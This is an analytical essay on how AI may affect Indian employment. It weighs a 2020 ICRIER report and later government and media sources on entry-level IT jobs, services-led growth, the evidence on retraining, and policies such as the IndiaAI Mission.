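Many employers and researchers think talk of disappearing jobs is exaggerated. Rajesh Varrier, who chairs the Indian arm of the IT services company Cognizant, argues in Business Today's *Freshers are not disappearing, their jobs are changing* (2026) that AI is changing entry-level work without abolishing it. The Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, an engineering university, similarly expects AI to automate routine tasks and change junior employees' responsibilities, even where their roles survive, according to a white paper covered in webindia123's *AI could change how young employees start their careers in India* (2026).

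ICRIER has moved in this direction too. Its *AI and Jobs*, a case study of the IT sector, is subtitled "This Time Is No Different" and carries much the same disclaimer about industry sponsors as the 2020 report. ICRIER's *Enabler not disruptor* cites a 2025 International Labour Organization study to argue that jobs are likely to evolve, but warns that India's structural problems should temper optimism. It also quotes an estimate from ServiceNow and Pearson that AI agents could reshape more than 10 million Indian jobs and create 3 million technology roles by 2030. ServiceNow sells such agents and Pearson sells training, so both have an interest in that forecast.

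Varrier could be right about the content of junior jobs even if their number falls sharply. A trainee who used to write simple code may now check code written by AI, but a firm may need one such trainee where it once needed three. The useful measure is therefore the number of graduates firms hire per million dollars of revenue. The optimists will have a reasonable case if that number stabilises at a lower level, but if it keeps falling, better junior jobs will do little for the graduates who aren't hired.

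Kanika Mahajan, Anisha Sharma and Mansi Wadhwa, writing for ICPP, are more concerned with the graduates whom firms turn away. They expect AI to worsen the existing shortage of good jobs and widen the skills divide. They want India to create productive jobs outside farming and more roles that technology complements.

Malik and Jain (2026), in *Interactions of Artificial Intelligence with India's Labour Market*, provide some support for this. They find that the risk of displacement is limited for now in the low-productivity sectors that employ the most people, but that these sectors may miss out on AI's benefits. They think AI may add to what people can do in knowledge-intensive services if workers acquire high-level skills. A graduate without those skills would then have to look for work in the sectors that gain least. ICPP and Varrier disagree less about AI than about whether the rest of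 the economy offers decent alternatives, which would make changes in the job market far less harmful.

### Can services still carry India's growth?

Mint also questions the growth model. A sharp slowdown in IT exports could weaken the rupee, push up interest rates and force the government to cut spending, which would cost jobs far beyond the IT industry. Mint points to the falling share prices of India's big IT firms as a sign that investors agree. But share prices reflect expected profits, which can move in the opposite direction from employment, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. A weaker rupee would also make Indian exports more competitive, which would offset some of the damage.

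Mint's remedy is manufacturing, where India accounts for only 2.9% of world output and 1.8% of goods exports. Those low figures could mean that India has plenty of room to grow or that it isn't good at manufacturing. Mint itself notes that the share has hardly moved in two decades.

The economists Raghuram Rajan, a former governor of India's central bank, and Rohit Lamba drew the opposite lesson in a 2024 interview with Project Syndicate. Manufacturing's share of Indian jobs has barely changed since the early 1980s, and people leaving farming have mostly gone into services and construction. They therefore see enormous potential for jobs in services, both exportable services and traditional ones such as retail and transport. India accounts for around 5% of world trade in services but less than 2% of trade in manufactured goods.

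Rajan and Lamba are persuasive about the past, but India's strength in exported services came from supplying cheap skilled labour, an advantage that AI reduces. Their case for retail and transport is stronger because AI threatens fewer jobs there, though many of those jobs pay poorly. Job creation in services has also lagged behind the sector's contribution to growth, according to HRKatha's account of the NITI Aayog study.

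Kathuria has not directly judged services-led growth. He comes closest in the 2020 report, in a short history of the software industry that attributes the industry's success to the firms themselves. Tata Consultancy Services made up for a shortage of trained staff by drawing on Tata's other businesses, and Infosys raised capital on the American stock market. Indian firms also worked hard to earn quality certificates, and by 2001 half of the world's software centres with Carnegie Mellon University's top rating were in India.

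This history gives some reason to think the industry can adapt again. A bank that lets AI write its payment software will still want a supplier it trusts to take responsibility when the software fails. Indian firms have a reputation for being trustworthy in this way, but they can use it to win business with far fewer programmers.

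## Reskilling and the other conditions for India to gain

In the 2020 report, Kathuria and his co-authors say AI's benefits depend on the economy creating new tasks as fast as AI takes over old ones, and on workers being able to do the new ones. These conditions are sensible, but most of the report's proposals on skills are for AI specialists and the companies that hire them, and offer little to someone who has lost a call-centre job. The government has since put much more money into AI, but its largest plan for retraining workers was still a proposal in late 2025.

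### Why the gains are conditional

Kathuria, Kedia and Kapilavai expect AI to widen the gap between owners and workers, and the gap between more and less skilled workers. When software does work that a company used to pay people for, part of the wage bill becomes profit. If the remaining work takes more skill, people with that skill also gain relative to those without it.

Suppose AI takes over the work of 100 clerks, and new services need 100 people to check its output. If all the clerks can learn the new work, employment doesn't fall. If only 20 can, firms compete for those 20 and raise their pay, while the other 80 look for jobs elsewhere and push down wages there. The authors warn that a lack of skills could leave most displaced workers unemployed even if AI creates more jobs than it destroys. They say meeting both conditions could "stabilize" inequality, but don't promise that it would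 reduce it.

Their prediction about skill looks less certain now than it did in 2020. NITI Aayog cites a Stanford study of customer-support teams in which AI assistance raised productivity and staff retention without job cuts. The least experienced agents gained the most, because the software passed on the best agents' habits. AI can therefore narrow the gap between skilled and unskilled workers who keep their jobs. It may also make employers less willing to pay for experience, and it doesn't help people they no longer hire.

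### Whom the skills proposals would help

The report's five main proposals are largely a response to its interviews with thirteen AI companies. Most of the companies thought India needed more skilled and experienced AI researchers, and several wanted more graduate courses in applied AI. Aspiring Minds had set up its own training because recruits lacked the right skills, though Artelus and Agrostar had found good researchers without much trouble.

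| Proposal | Example in the 2020 report | Who would gain first |
|---|---|---|
| AI in technical curricula | About 23 institutes already offered a B.Tech in AI | Engineering students |
| Social science in AI training | Social scientists help to build algorithms and assess their effects | AI students, and people whom the systems affect |
| Links between students and employers in each sector | IBM's agreements with three states, part of a plan for over 200,000 women students | Science and engineering students |
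| A marketplace for AI specialists | A laboratory run by Nvidia and Bennett University trains 300 interns | Start-ups and specialists |
| Recruitment from abroad | France's fast-track visa for technology workers | Start-ups and foreign specialists |

The social science proposal is the most original. An engineer might train a lending system on past loans without asking who could reach a bank branch. A sociologist would be more likely to consider this. Kathuria's school at Shiv Nadar University applies a similar idea to education in general. Its students take common core courses and electives from across the university, though the school's statement doesn't mention AI.

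A new engineering curriculum would come too late for, for example, a 32-year-old woman with a commerce degree and eight years in a call centre. The marketplace is for people who already have AI skills, and recruitment from abroad would bring in more of them. Links between colleges and employers might help her if they were open to working adults, but the report describes them as a scheme for students. The report says that displaced workers will need reskilling, but does not specify who should pay for it, how long it should last or what job should follow.

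Kathuria (2018) suggests in his slides that technology could widen access to new opportunities, including through programmes for displaced or vulnerable people. In a later article, *Technological advancement and employment changes*, Aakash Dev and Kathuria (2025) used the Consumer Pyramids Household Survey, a large private survey of Indian households. They found that the share of low-skilled workers had fallen steadily across sectors, and that job prospects had worsened, particularly after the pandemic. They want India to train low-skilled workers, especially women, for better-paid, higher-skilled jobs.

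The decline in the share of low-skilled workers doesn't show that technology pushed them out, because rising education and the pandemic could also have reduced their share. The economists Jean Drèze and Anmol Somanchi have argued that the survey misses many poor households. If it missed more of them over time, it would show a falling share of low-skilled workers even if the true share had not changed.

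### Does retraining work?

Kathuria, Kedia and Kapilavai support their skills proposals with examples of existing schemes, but give no evidence that any of these schemes raised employment or pay. Some Indian training has raised both. In *Learning and Earning*, Pushkar Maitra and Subha Mani (2017) studied a six-month subsidised tailoring course for women from poor households in Delhi. They offered places at random, so later differences between women with and without an offer should reflect the offer. Within months of the course, women with an offer were 6 percentage points more likely to be employed, worked about 2.5 more hours a week and earned 150% more than the others. The gains persisted 18 months after the course.

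The 150% increase is large partly because average earnings, counting women with no paid work, started low. The course also taught a trade that a woman could practise at home with a sewing machine. Someone who loses an office job starts from a higher wage and may have to find a new employer.

Results are usually smaller in poorer countries. The World Bank economist David McKenzie reviewed such trials in *How Effective Are Active Labor Market Policies in Developing Countries?* (2017) and found that for every 100 people offered vocational training, only two or three got a job they would not otherwise have had.

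Some of the best evidence on retraining workers who have lost their jobs comes from the United States. Benjamin Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, studied a federal programme for people who had lost their jobs because of foreign trade. Some officials judged applications more strictly than others, so similar workers got different decisions partly by chance. Accepted workers earned about $50,000 more in total over the next ten years than similar workers who were refused, even though they gave up roughly $10,000 in pay while training. By the tenth year, however, their annual earnings were no higher.

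That programme also paid people an income while they trained, whereas India has only limited unemployment insurance. Suppose the call-centre worker earned 25,000 rupees a month and gives up 150,000 rupees in wages to take a six-month full-time course. If her new job pays 3,000 rupees a month more, she needs 50 months to earn that back, and by then AI may have changed the new job too. A free course wouldn't solve this, but a monthly allowance or a paid apprenticeship might.

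Employers seem to be moving away from hiring large numbers of people and then training them, and prefer candidates who already have specialised AI skills, according to Business Today's *India adds 2.6 AI jobs for every role lost* (2026). More of the cost of training then falls on workers and colleges.

### Training cannot fill jobs that don't exist

Even good training may only affect who gets the available jobs. Deccan Herald's *Tech takeover of jobs* gives the example of automation that displaces factory workers and creates jobs for technicians. Total employment then depends on how many factories buy the new machines and whether other industries grow enough to hire the remaining workers. In the earlier example, if the new services need 20 people instead of 100, training all the clerks still leaves 80 without those jobs.

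This objection fits Kathuria's own reasoning. New tasks are the first of the 2020 report's two conditions, but its skills proposals address only the second. His 2018 argument about why companies create too few jobs points towards subsidies for hiring as well as training.

The usual reply is that employers would hire more people if they could find suitable candidates. The Times of India's *Can India turn AI threat into its next IT boom* cites an estimate by the testing company Mercer Mettl that only 42.6% of Indian graduates are employable. The article also predicts that many semi-skilled roles will last and grow, including frontline sales, bank relationship managers and after-sales support. The call-centre worker could do any of these jobs with fairly little training, so preparing for one is more useful to her than a course in machine learning.

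The case for reskilling is strongest for specialists. India's presentation to BRICS puts the country's shortage of AI talent at 53% in 2026, and more training could clearly fill some of those jobs. The case is weaker for ordinary graduates, because more than 10 million students leave college each year and an employability score measures how many people meet a standard without showing how many vacancies exist for them. ICRIER adds that skilling is slow, especially among informal workers, whom a scheme for technology staff would hardly reach.

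Critics have suggested other remedies. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan (2026), in *Reskilling Alone Won't Save Us From the AI Shock*, want India to build its own computing capacity, deepen its research and create new institutions. This could make India less dependent on foreign suppliers, but data centres and laboratories employ few former call-centre staff. A column in The Indian Express proposes requiring companies whose use of AI destroys jobs to create an equal number. Such a rule would penalise an established firm that automates but not a new competitor that never hired anyone. It would also give firms a reason to avoid hiring.

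### What India has done since 2020

The 2020 report's other conditions concern institutions. It called for one lead agency for AI, with clear links to ministries and states, and noted that a government task force had recommended 1,200 crore rupees (12 billion rupees) over five years. It also called for the government's data website to become a national resource for AI, with common standards and anonymised records. It said farming, health and other socially useful applications might need public support, since the market would not spread AI everywhere.

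India has acted on several of these ideas. In March 2024 the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, with a budget of about 10,372 crore rupees (roughly $1.25 billion) over five years. That is almost nine times what the task force had asked for, and well above the 7,000 crore programme on which the 2020 report based its forecast of returns. The largest share pays for computing power. The rest supports a shared data platform, start-ups, work on AI safety, university courses and training labs in smaller cities. The government also runs FutureSkills Prime with NASSCOM, which offers working people online courses in AI and other technologies.

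In its October 2025 jobs roadmap, NITI Aayog complained that many ministries were running separate training schemes, and proposed an India AI Talent Mission to bring them together. The mission would teach AI from school to university, attract talent from abroad and retrain the existing workforce on a very large scale. It would also work with the IndiaAI Mission to provide open-source tools and a national network of computers, to give skilled people a reason to stay.

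The first two aims closely resemble the 2020 proposals. The third would do more for displaced workers, and the roadmap says that junior customer-support staff will need new skills. But the new jobs it names include AI architect and "Neurohaptic Engineer", which are very different from answering calls about late deliveries. NITI Aayog's hopeful case, in which customer-service employment grows to 3.1 million, depends on many jobs that are more ordinary than these.

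The finance ministry's economists are more cautious. In the Economic Survey 2025-26's *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, they argue that India should not spend scarce money pursuing the largest AI models. They prefer smaller systems for particular sectors, built on open and interoperable foundations. They want experiments to come first, with binding rules only where the risks are greatest. They also want India to pace adoption. AI could displace workers faster than the economy can absorb them, but too much delay could trap firms in low productivity.

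India can control how quickly its ministries and state-owned banks adopt AI, but it can't slow down an American insurer that decides to replace its call centre in Gurugram with software. Jobs like those in that call centre are the most at risk.

The survey's economists also tested a model of American business and information services from March 2016 to July 2025. Employment in these industries rose less with economic growth after December 2022, soon after ChatGPT was released, and they found no comparable change in the rest of the private sector. They call this a structural shift but don't claim that AI caused it. Growth already creates few jobs in India, so even a small further weakening of the link between growth and jobs would be serious.

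They are less careful when they cite Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025) as reassuring evidence that job prospects differ only slightly between occupations with high and low exposure to AI. The three researchers reported a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations. Young Indian graduates applying to IT firms are in much the same position as those workers.

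V. Anantha Nageswaran, the Chief Economic Adviser, whose office prepares the survey, has gone further and told young people to learn skills that AI cannot replace. According to Business Today's *'MBA era is over'* (2026), which reported the advice, he also said that the advantages of software and management degrees were largely a product of globalisation. His advice is in tension with putting AI into every technical degree, though a country of India's size needs both electricians and engineers.

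### Who captures the gains

Training also does not determine who owns the technology. Kapoor and Saad warn that investors and business elites could take most of the gains from AI, and that much of the value could flow abroad even if Indian firms become more productive. They want the government to encourage private investors in India. That would keep more of the profit in the country, but it would go to Indian shareholders, who are unlikely to include displaced workers.

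In a 2025 column on the Airtel and Perplexity deal, Suri and Kathuria point out that the "free" subscription gives Perplexity access to large amounts of sensitive personal data, while Airtel gains data of its own. Customers get a useful product for a year, but the data they hand over and the habits they form may benefit the companies for much longer. Suri and Kathuria want competition authorities to demand full transparency about such deals and judge each on its merits. They also note a parliamentary committee's call for rules that restrain powerful technology companies before they do damage.

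The government's economists share part of this concern, since they want the value of India's data to stay in the country and benefit its people. But keeping data in India doesn't determine how companies share profits with workers or customers. Competition rules could at least keep prices down and give new firms a chance to compete.

Kathuria has become warier of large technology companies, at least in print. The 2020 report, which Google helped pay for, welcomed a partnership between NITI Aayog and Google that it expected to "unlock massive training initiatives". Its warnings were mostly about unfair or unreliable systems. It proposed that public bodies assess an algorithm's effect on fairness and publish the results where feasible, and that people harmed by an algorithm should be able to challenge it and seek compensation. The government's AI guidelines of November 2025 rely mainly on existing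 laws and voluntary measures, so if a faulty system wrongly refuses someone a loan or a benefit, that person may still struggle to find out why.
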